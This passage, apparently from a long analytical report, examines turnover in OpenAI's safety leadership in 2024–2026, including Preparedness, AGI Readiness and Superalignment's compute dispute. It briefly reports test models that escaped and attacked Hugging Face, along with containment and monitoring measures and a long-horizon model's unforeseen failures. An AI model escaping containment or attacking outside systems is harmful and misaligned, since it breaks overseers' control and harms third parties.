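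Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist in February 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026) that OpenAI wanted him to study how AI and AGI would reshape society and to produce analysis to help institutions prepare. This was close to what Brundage had called the world's readiness. Achiam gave a similar description when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, saying that he tried to think about AI's social and economic side effects and its consequences for national and international security, according to Techyes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (2026).

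Achiam held the post for less than six months. In early July 2026, he told colleagues that he would leave later that month, after nearly nine years at the company. He did not give one specific reason, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), and OpenAI did not name a replacement.

吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Achiam lost the power to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist, which would make the change a serious demotion. The claim deserves little weight because 吕 gave no source and OpenAI's framework assigns the review of safety tests to the Safety Advisory Group.

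### A similar team in 2026

OpenAI had meanwhile set up another team, Strategic Futures, to do much of what AGI Readiness had done. The small team reported to Kwon, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was due to start as its head on 6 July 2026. In *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball listed the team's subjects as catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, the labour market, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society. The team would work on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. Kwon wanted Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

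Ball would not have taken the job without a guarantee of intellectual independence. He would not need OpenAI's approval to publish his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, though he accepted that he might be unable to comment on lawsuits, future products and other confidential plans. Brundage had left OpenAI partly because of its publishing constraints, so this is a significant concession. But the terms Ball described cover his personal writing, and he did not mention a similar freedom for his staff's research.

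OpenAI's decision to form the new team suggests that it still wanted this kind of advice and was not getting enough of it from the people it had moved to other teams in 2024. Other explanations are possible. Axios emphasised Ball's knowledge of government, which was probably more valuable to OpenAI in 2026 than in 2024.

### What an advisory team loses when a company splits it up

If the team that designed a test for dangerous biological capabilities is gone, another team can still run the test on the next model. An advisory team has less to hand over, since much of its value lies in noticing questions that nobody else is working on.

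Adler, for example, told The Cognitive Revolution that he knew of no rigorous analysis at OpenAI of how quickly AI might begin to improve itself, or of why the company believed this would be safe. He said one might exist without his knowledge. A researcher who joins another team could still write that analysis, but it would have to compete with the new manager's priorities.

Splitting up the team also makes it harder for its members to get information. Adler said that even in AGI Readiness, it was sometimes hard to tell which models were coming and what they would be able to do, because OpenAI had restricted access to information. Brundage could put questions to executives and the board as part of his job, but a policy researcher several levels lower has less chance of getting an answer.

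In his farewell message, which Obsolete printed, Brundage recalled colleagues saying they were sad he was leaving because he had often been willing to raise concerns. He thought people overestimated the risks of speaking up, and told his colleagues they had an obligation to do it. If they had been relying on him to ask awkward questions, transferring his projects to Achiam would not have filled that informal role.

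Dispersing a policy team can bring its work closer to the people who build the models. 智东西 reported that OpenAI had spent the previous year breaking down barriers between its research and policy teams, and that researchers including Boaz Barak and Noam Brown now took part in policy work. These researchers probably know more about upcoming models than Brundage's team did. But for most of them policy is a second job, and they are likely to put it off when a model is due.

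## The search for a new head of Preparedness and what became of the post

On 27 December 2025, nine months after Candela gave up the post, Altman announced on X that OpenAI was hiring a head of Preparedness. Within six weeks the company had hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic. He held the job for about six months, if the Financial Times is right that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists but does not appear to have named a new head.

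### The job OpenAI advertised

SiliconANGLE (2025) found the listing on OpenAI's careers site, and the full text survives on a venture capital firm's job board. OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* placed the job in Safety Systems, which Johannes Heidecke then led, and offered equity plus base pay of $555,000 a year, listed as a single figure rather than the top of a range.

The new head would run the technical side of the Preparedness Framework from start to finish. For biology, the head would describe the ways someone could use a model to make a pathogen (a "threat model"), build tests of whether a new model made any of them easier, and oversee safeguards to block those routes. The head would then guide the interpretation of the results to inform launch decisions, and revise the framework as new risks or capabilities appeared. OpenAI wanted tests that would hold up across "rapid product cycles".

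Quartz fairly described the role as "less about moral philosophy and more about industrial plumbing". OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, security or a related field, along with experience of rigorously testing complex systems and of managing technical teams or running projects across several of them. It did not specify a degree or a number of years of experience. Experience in biosecurity, threat modelling or deceptive AI was only "nice to have". The ideal candidate would also excel at "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines", a requirement that could apply to almost any senior job at a software company.

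Early in 2025, OpenAI spread the team's work over several groups and put governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The advertisement is good evidence that by December the company thought it lacked a "directly responsible leader" who would make tests, threat models and safeguards fit together. The most likely explanation is that the separate groups had been hard to coordinate. OpenAI gave a different reason, that its models were becoming more capable and its safeguards more complex, and both could be true.

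The job listing is much weaker evidence of how much power came with the post. The head had to ensure that test results would "inform" launch decisions, which suggests that others would make those decisions. OpenAI did not mention any right to delay a release or take a disagreement to the board, or anything like the monthly report that the 2023 framework required. The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and would need other parts of the company to adopt the team's work.

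None of this proves that the post was weak. Job advertisements seldom describe veto powers, and someone Altman trusted could have had far more influence than the listing suggests. The salary doesn't show how much influence the post had, because it reflects what good candidates could earn elsewhere.

### The risks Altman named

Altman described a broader job than the one in the listing. Fortune reported that he wanted someone to reduce harms, including those to cybersecurity and users' mental health, and that he warned applicants to expect "a stressful job". *OpenAI is hiring a “Head of Preparedness” as threat of AI intelligence ramps up* reported that he called the effect on mental health "something we saw a preview of in 2025". A family had sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life.

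Altman also wanted to understand more precisely how people could abuse the models' capabilities, and to have grounds for confidence that self-improving systems would be safe to run. O'Brien, in *Sam Altman is hiring someone to worry about the dangers of AI*, summarised the job as mental health, cybersecurity and "runaway AI", and The Verge captioned the picture "ISO corporate scapegoat".

The 2025 framework includes cybersecurity and self-improvement as Tracked Categories, but not mental health, which OpenAI's job listing mentions only once, among the benefits for employees. Mental health also fits the framework badly. A chatbot may harm many vulnerable users over months of conversation, which is a different kind of danger from a single attack that kills thousands and calls for different tests and experts.

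If Altman meant that the new head would be responsible for users' mental health, the job had grown to include an urgent problem with current products, which would compete for attention with catastrophic risks that had not yet materialised. Otherwise, his post was misleading about the work. The listing is the better guide to the job, since OpenAI wrote it to tell applicants what they would be doing.

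### Two common mistakes about the post

Madry had become head of Preparedness more than two years before OpenAI advertised the job, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI* called it a "new role". So did *OpenAI is hiring a "Head of Preparedness"*, even though that article dated the team to 2023. OpenAI wrote in the listing that it had invested in preparedness work "across multiple generations of frontier models".

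Candela succeeded Madry, as Obsolete reported, but Candela's move drew much less press coverage, so it is easy to mistake Madry for the last person to hold the job.

Leaving out Candela makes the vacancy look much longer than it was. Altman's post came more than seventeen months after Madry's reassignment, but nine months after Candela's move. The omission also hides that OpenAI had lost two heads of Preparedness, which is harder to explain by one person's circumstances.

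### Scandinaro's appointment

Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on 3 February 2026. The Verge's *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* described his previous job there as an AGI safety role. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* noted that former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic because they were worried about OpenAI's focus on products and its safety measures. That history made the hire something of a coup. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" for the role.

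Neither man said much about what the job would involve. In the part of the announcement reproduced in VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*, Altman wrote that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and would need "commensurate safeguards". Scandinaro wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was a lot to do and little time. These remarks are plainly about catastrophic risk and do not mention mental health, which was prominent in Altman's December post.

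Altman planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the company. The head of a small team cannot change how other teams work without support from senior leaders, so if Altman followed through, Scandinaro had more power than the job listing described. Altman did not say what the changes would be, and it is not clear whether OpenAI made them.

Scandinaro arrived just after OpenAI disclosed that a new coding model was rated High in cybersecurity and so needed safeguards before release.

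The announcement of the hire came only 38 days after Altman's December post. OpenAI evidently had little trouble finding someone once it advertised, which makes the previous nine months harder to explain. The company may have been searching privately. It may also have believed that the divided arrangement of early 2025 could work without a head, and changed its mind as the models improved.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

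Five months after Scandinaro's appointment, OpenAI reorganised the management above him. Heidecke told staff in the week of 6 July 2026 that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run Safety Systems since 2024. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the preparedness evaluations among his areas of work.

*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), a WIRED report based on a memo to staff by chief research officer Mark Chen, describes the changes. OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. OpenAI was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke, according to TNW.

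Zeff wrote that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, while TNW at one point described the reorganisation as following his exit. He may have left because OpenAI had put a research executive above his organisation, or OpenAI may have used his departure to make that change. Chen thanked him and did not say why he left.

In the memo, Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In December, the company had tried to solve much the same problem by advertising for one person to connect the tests, threat models and safeguards. Chen addressed it by putting research and safety under the same boss.

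The two solutions are compatible, since Glaese could have overseen everything while Scandinaro kept the work on catastrophic risk together under her. But the change probably left him further from Chen and Altman. With Preparedness inside Safety Systems, he would have reported to Jain, and Jain to Glaese, so a warning from his team would have had to go through at least two managers before reaching either of them.

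Jain was taking over an unsettled organisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July. Her one-year term had probably ended by then, but she knew as well as anyone how the group had reached its judgements. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

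Executives on the commercial side also left that year, including the heads of the Sora video app, OpenAI for Science and enterprise sales (Fortune, 2026). With so many people leaving, the loss of several safety leaders in one summer is weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety than it would be at a stable company. Their departures still left fewer people who remembered why the existing tests and safeguards were designed as they were.

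### Whether OpenAI disbanded the team

The reported closure came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and TNW relayed the Financial Times' August report. TNW did not ask OpenAI for comment before publishing, which it later acknowledged was a mistake, and it added the company's denial on 18 August. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

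| Point | Financial Times, as relayed by TNW and Calcalist | OpenAI's statement to TNW |
|---|---|---|
| The team | OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026 | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| The work | Continues in existing teams, divided by subject | Continues under research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| The people in charge | Senior staff, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity | The research leaders, all reporting to Jain |
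| Scandinaro | Still at OpenAI, now working on the safety of self-improving AI | Not mentioned |

The two accounts agree on how the work is divided, and OpenAI does not deny making changes. Calcalist quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as a way to integrate safety more deeply with model development.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the people doing this work still form a team. A company can disband a team without dismissing anyone or dropping any of its tasks, so OpenAI's having three research leaders does not by itself refute the Financial Times. Settling this would require knowing whether their staff still share plans, a budget and a manager responsible only for catastrophic risk, which OpenAI has not said.

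OpenAI's statement suggests that Preparedness may no longer have its own head. If the research leaders all report to Jain, who oversees all of safety, there is no obvious place between them for that role. The team could exist without a head, as it apparently did for most of 2025. But on either account, the job OpenAI advertised in December, which made one person responsible for the whole process from threat model to safeguard, seems to have disappeared.

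Two of OpenAI's other job listings weakly support the denial. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* both describe a Preparedness team dedicated to critical risks. Neither listing has a date, and companies often leave old descriptions on their careers pages after a reorganisation.

The second listing helps more in explaining Scandinaro's reported move, because it places the safety of self-improving AI inside Preparedness. He may have gone from leading the whole team to leading only its work on self-improvement. If so, he could be the unnamed leader for self-improvement in OpenAI's statement, and the two accounts would mostly agree. Neither OpenAI nor Scandinaro has confirmed this.

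TNW called Scandinaro's new role narrower and, on most accounts, harder. He would still be working on catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would keep his expertise despite losing him as head of Preparedness. Madry, by contrast, went to reasoning research, and Candela went to healthcare.

Calcalist also repeated an anonymous source's remark to the Financial Times that staff felt "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". It is unclear from the article whether "the ball" meant safety or the competition with Anthropic. Calcalist wrongly calls AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment the predecessors of Preparedness, which existed alongside both.

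### Who leads the work now

The August statement remains the best public account of what became of the post. Jain is responsible for the work and, under the July arrangement, reports to Glaese. OpenAI's spokesperson called her "our head of safety" without the word "interim", so the company may have made her appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. OpenAI did not name the three research leaders. As of early December 2026, it seems not to have announced a new head of Preparedness.

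OpenAI was still using the framework a month after the reported disbanding. On 1 September, it applied the framework in designating Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so somebody was still running tests and judging the results against the framework's thresholds. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them when its own staff use them, and guards against misuse after release.

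Departures continued when David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned. He argued in The Atlantic that the company had "thrived by trial and error". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report on 4 October. Robinson had not run Preparedness, so his exit did not change its leadership.

### How long each head lasted

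The dates are approximate because OpenAI did not publicly announce when Madry or Candela left the post, and the end date for Scandinaro's term comes from the Financial Times.

| Head of Preparedness | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 | Mid-July 2024 | About 9 months |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela (with Lilian Weng until November 2024) | Second half of July 2024 | About 24 March 2025 | About 8 months |
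| Nobody publicly named | About 24 March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About 10 months |
| Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | End of July 2026, if the report is right | About 6 months |
| Nobody publicly named | End of July 2026, if the report is right | Early December 2026 | About 4 months |

TNW put Scandinaro's term at around five months, but almost six months passed between Altman's announcement of the hire and the end of July. Scandinaro may have started some time after the announcement, which would make TNW's figure closer.

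By these figures, OpenAI has had a named head of Preparedness for about 23 of the team's first 37 months. The average term was less than eight months, shorter than the one-year term of the Safety Advisory Group's rotating chair. The longest period in the table is the ten months without a head, which included the first nine and a half months of the 2025 framework.

OpenAI has not said that Scandinaro gave up the title. If he still holds it, he has been head for ten months, longer than either of his predecessors. The reporting lines in the company's statement make it unlikely that he does. OpenAI could clear this up by naming the current head or confirming that the post is vacant.

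## The view that product work displaced catastrophic-risk work

Some former employees and outside critics say the short terms and long vacancies arose because OpenAI came to put products ahead of work on catastrophic risks. Jan Leike, the co-leader of Superalignment, made this charge when he resigned in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, made it that August. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, saw Candela's 2025 job change as part of the same pattern and expected competition to push companies to release models faster and with fewer safeguards.

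None of them set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Commercial deadlines compete with risk work for computing power, staff time and status.
2. People who press for caution lose influence.
3. They leave, or OpenAI moves them to other work.
4. Their posts stay empty and their teams close.

The view depends mostly on its first premise, that risk work was losing out to products. If that premise is false, the departures could have many other causes.

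### The promise of 20% of compute

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Superalignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power to test their methods on large models.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller amount in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, among others, took part in the decisions. The team did publish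 an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had stymied its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

According to one of these sources, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or one or two units a year followed by a large amount at the end. Under the last reading, OpenAI would have owed the team very little by May 2024. The promise also did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 1,000 units by 2026, 5 units would be 0.5% of its compute.

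The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could technically still keep its promise, and Fortune was too early in writing "never delivered" in the headline of Kahn's article. But if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute later, it could have told the team so.

Kwon replied to the July 2024 U.S. Senate letter that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), and Altman restated the promise on X the next day. Kwon also wrote that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The original announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". But it expected them to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and described its work on misuse and ChatGPT's safety as additional. If that work now counts towards the 20%, the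 promise has become much easier to keep.

### Leike's resignation and the loss of influence

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, according to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

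OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was closing Superalignment and would reassign them. John Schulman, who took over the alignment work, left in August and gave a much milder explanation than Leike's. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him.

Kahn's sources also support the second premise, that people who pressed for caution lost influence. They said Ilya Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Sutskever had voted as a board member to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the team's compute problems worsened after that, though a sixth said the problems had existed from the start.

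If the shortage began with the team, competition from products is a good explanation. If it began when Sutskever ended up on the losing side of a boardroom fight, it may have had more to do with his part in that fight than with the team's subject. Most likely both played a part, since five sources described an existing problem that was getting worse.

Other safety researchers also seem to have been on the losing side of the dispute over Altman's removal. About 740 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Gizmodo checked a copy with 702 signatures and did not find Leike, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner or Cullen O'Keefe, all of whom later left. They may have signed later, but their views on safety are hard to separate from their position in the dispute.

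Dean Ball appears to have made a harsher version of this point in a reply to a reader on Hyperdimensional, two years before OpenAI hired him. The reply called Leike and others unreliable narrators because they had "just lost an internal power struggle", and noted that Google DeepMind and Meta had also merged such teams into wider research. The caution is fair, but Leike was describing his own team's budget, and several other people confirmed his account. Kokotajlo had been prepared to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth to avoid signing an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which makes him sincere, though he could still be wrong.

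TNW reported that Leike repeated the phrase about shiny products to the Financial Times in August 2026. This adds little evidence for the view, because he had left OpenAI more than two years earlier and had since joined Anthropic, its main rival.

It is also unclear how much Superalignment's troubles explain about Preparedness. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike in 2024 by promising more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories of how to make future models safe. Testing was Preparedness's job, so the team should have gained from the change. OpenAI moved Madry to other research only two months later, but the company named successors straight away, and nobody has reported that it refused his team compute.

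### Competition for resources in 2026

Later reporting suggests that competition for compute extended well beyond safety teams. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article based on interviews with ten current and former employees, reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. Those who did not work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, often got no credits or too few to test whether an idea worked. A former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

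Three of the people who left show how mixed the evidence is:

- **Jerry Tworek**, a vice president of research, wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data. He asked for more compute and staff, and OpenAI's leaders refused. But people familiar with the dispute said that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach, which is an ordinary reason to turn down a project.
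- **Andrea Vallone** led research on how models should behave. Two people said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. This is the clearest conflict between a product and safety in the article, but the harm is not a catastrophic risk in OpenAI's sense.
- **Tom Cunningham**, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

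The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected, even though they made products. The article therefore describes a company putting its resources into one kind of model, rather than a simple contest between products and safety.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the critics, because such research includes making models more capable. Chen mentioned the goal of an automated researcher, but he gave no figure for safety work.

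Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a stronger model. He advertised for a new head of Preparedness the same month, so the pressure on the product did not stop him from recruiting for catastrophic-risk work. TNW reported that he later told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That instruction is harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether he counted any safety work as a side quest.

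Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. She was also concerned that the board members who arrived after Altman's reinstatement had less safety experience. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI needed a great deal of compute, but said the company's mission did not necessarily need it. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but her account matches the farewell message she wrote long before the trial.

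### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. That is a loss of 47%, but both figures are approximate. A drop from 28 to 17 would be a loss of 39%, and a drop from 32 to 15 would be a loss of 53%.

He described a slow and steady exodus during 2024, probably meaning from January to late August. He had left in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from former colleagues or public announcements.

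Kokotajlo did not name the people he had counted. Goldman names ten who left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman. Adding Kokotajlo himself, Saunders, Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe makes 14, though this could be a coincidence. If these are the people he counted, they did not all quit in despair. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information, and Schulman had been one of the main people behind ChatGPT. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up", but acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them.

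Kokotajlo probably left most of the Preparedness team out of his count. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members after Leike and Sutskever resigned. If he counted all of them, his figure could include only a few people from the rest of the company. The figure is therefore mainly evidence about the collapse of Superalignment, and using it to measure all of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk is a mistake.

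Kokotajlo also seems to have counted how many of a fixed group of people remained, which leaves out new hires. If OpenAI had hired ten safety researchers in those months, its safety staff would have fallen from 30 to 26 rather than 16. On the other hand, some of the 16 had moved to other teams. Kokotajlo said some of those people could still work on similar projects, which leaves open what the others were doing.

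Whether 47% was unusual depends on the comparison group. At that rate, a company of 770 would have lost about 360 people in eight months, and no losses on that scale were reported. Safety researchers are better compared with other experienced AI researchers, whom rival companies were eager to hire, but OpenAI has not published a departure rate for them. If similar research teams lost 20% of their members over the same months, the probability that a group of 30 would lose 14 or more by chance would be about one in a thousand. If similar teams lost 35%, it would be about one in eight. Both figures understate the probability because they treat each resignation as independent, and colleagues often leave together.

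Campbell testified that about half of her AGI Readiness team left OpenAI instead of taking other jobs there when the company closed the team, according to a trial report republished by Sarkariforms. Losing about half the members may be normal when OpenAI closes a team of specialists. If so, we can learn less from the resignations than from the decisions to close the teams.

### The case for ordinary turnover

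OpenAI was losing senior people of every kind. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported in August 2024 that only three of the 11 founders remained and that the vice president of consumer product, Peter Deng, had also left. When Murati and others resigned the next month, Altman wrote that leadership changes were "a natural part of companies", especially fast-growing and demanding ones, according to Quartz. TNW's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* counted at least 12 senior executives who left in 2025. Business Insider had counted 14 more by late August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*.

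These executives left for different reasons. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, stepped down after a diagnosis of chronic illness, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, wanted to start something new. A source told Axios that people saw the 2026 exits as an overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Denise Dresser announced she was leaving as chief revenue officer after eight months, about as long as Madry or Candela led Preparedness. A short tenure in a senior job at OpenAI is therefore poor evidence that the company neglects the work that job covers.

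Madry and Candela also stayed at OpenAI when they gave up the post. Someone who thought the company was reckless would be unlikely to accept another job there, let alone an internship. Critics can reply that moving people from risk work to reasoning and healthcare is the displacement they describe. But if resigning and staying both count as evidence for the argument, its third premise fits almost any career, and testing it requires knowing the reasons for each move.

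What happened to the posts afterwards gives the critics a better reply. Bill Peebles, listed in the table, ran the video app Sora. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports his departure.

| Post | Who left it, and when | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Sutskever, May 2024 | Named Pachocki |
| Co-leader of Superalignment | Leike, May 2024 | Dissolved the team |
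| Head of Preparedness | Madry, July 2024 | Named Candela and Weng |
| Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | Brundage, October 2024 | Closed the team |
| Head of Preparedness | Candela, March 2025 | Named nobody for about ten months |
| Head of Sora | Peebles, April 2026 | Had already announced the end of Sora |
| Chief futurist | Achiam, July 2026 | Named nobody |
| Chief revenue officer | Dresser, August 2026 | Named Dali Rajic |

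OpenAI quickly replaced its chief scientist and its head of revenue, but left several posts concerned with long-term risk empty or closed the teams around them. Ordinary turnover explains why people leave, but not this difference. But the table is a small selection, and Sora, a consumer product, fared no better than Superalignment. OpenAI seems to have protected the work closest to its main models and revenue, and been more willing to give up everything else.

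### Which parts of the argument hold up

The first premise is well supported for Superalignment and for research outside OpenAI's main line of models. It is plausible but largely unproven for Preparedness. The second premise also fits Superalignment, although the fight over Altman makes the cause hard to isolate. An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that Madry was once the only safety figure with any power, but that remark is not enough evidence to extend the second premise to Preparedness.

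The third premise is true of Leike and Kokotajlo, and partly true of Brundage, who objected to publishing constraints but also had other reasons. It fits Candela badly, and nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about Madry's move to say whether it applies to him. The fourth premise is right about AGI Readiness and about the ten months after Candela left the Preparedness post, but OpenAI filled that post in 2024 and again in 2026.

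A narrower claim still holds, that OpenAI concentrated on its main models and products, and some of its work on catastrophic risk lost out along with other long-term projects. This can be true without anyone at the company having been hostile to safety. It is still a serious criticism, because a company that thinks its models could help to kill thousands of people should not let preventing that compete for resources on the same terms as a video generator.

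In 2024, some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought that AGI was decades away and that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overhyped, so they would have seen little harm in moving people to other work. That became harder to believe after OpenAI rated one of its own models Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a few figures for each year since 2023:

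- **Headcount by team**, with new hires, resignations, dismissals and internal transfers shown separately. If safety staff grew as fast as other research staff, the departures would matter much less.
- **Departure rates for researchers of similar seniority**, inside and outside safety. A large gap would count heavily against ordinary turnover.
- **Safety's share of compute**, with a definition of what counts, and with catastrophic-risk testing and alignment research separated from everyday product safety. The number of refused requests would help too, since a team that stops asking can appear to have enough.
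- **Reasons for leaving, by team**, preferably from anonymous exit interviews conducted by an outside firm. Public farewells are unreliable, because people who hope to work in the industry again have good reason to be polite.
- **Time taken to fill senior posts** in safety, research and commercial work.

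## The view that safety work was merged into model development

OpenAI's leaders say the company moved its work on catastrophic risk closer to the people who train the models, where it can do more good. They deny that products pushed this work out. They have made this case only in brief remarks about each reorganisation.

### What OpenAI said each time

When Altman replaced Madry in July 2024, he called the change "part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas reported. He gave Weng part of the job, which brought Preparedness closer to Safety Systems, not to model development.

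In April 2025, a spokesperson described to Obsolete a reorganisation that centralised risk judgements under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) but dispersed the testing.

OpenAI began citing model development as a reason for reorganizing its safety teams in July 2026, when it put them under Mia Glaese, a research executive. Mark Chen told Zeff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A month later, Greg Brockman gave a similar reason for redistributing Preparedness's work. According to Calcalist, he said OpenAI's technological advances required "more robust" safeguards and the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

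OpenAI was probably solving a different problem with each of these changes, though its statements could also describe a single plan to gather its safety teams, then give them common rules, and finally place the specialists among the researchers. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* still described Preparedness as the team that identified, forecast and measured catastrophic risks, alongside separate teams for alignment research and for policing misuse, and gave no indication of a merger.

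OpenAI had also once argued for keeping safety work separate. In a passage of its 2023 framework quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the company promised "a dedicated team" to oversee the technical work and called this work critical to its decisions. The closest OpenAI has come to explaining the change is Chen's remark that it now trains and releases models much faster.

### The case for merging

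The best argument for merging is that safety staff can test models earlier. A separate team often receives a nearly finished model. If the team finds that the model can coach a beginner through making a pathogen, the company can delay the launch, add a filter, or release the model anyway. A biologist who works with the training team can test unfinished versions and ask the researchers to change the training. Earlier changes require less rework, so the researchers have less reason to resist them.

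People who work on model development also know how to get the most out of a model. A tester who uses it clumsily will underestimate the danger. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European AI laws. The framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A separate, central risk team can also become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, as TNW described in its article on the end of Preparedness. An engineer who finds a flaw in a system they run can often just fix it.

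OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains the company's best example of safety work done as part of model development. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. A separate team that only wrote reports could not have made all of these changes.

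OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, before the reported closure of Preparedness, so the company could already work this way while it had a separate team. The example is good evidence of close cooperation, but not of a need to disband the team.

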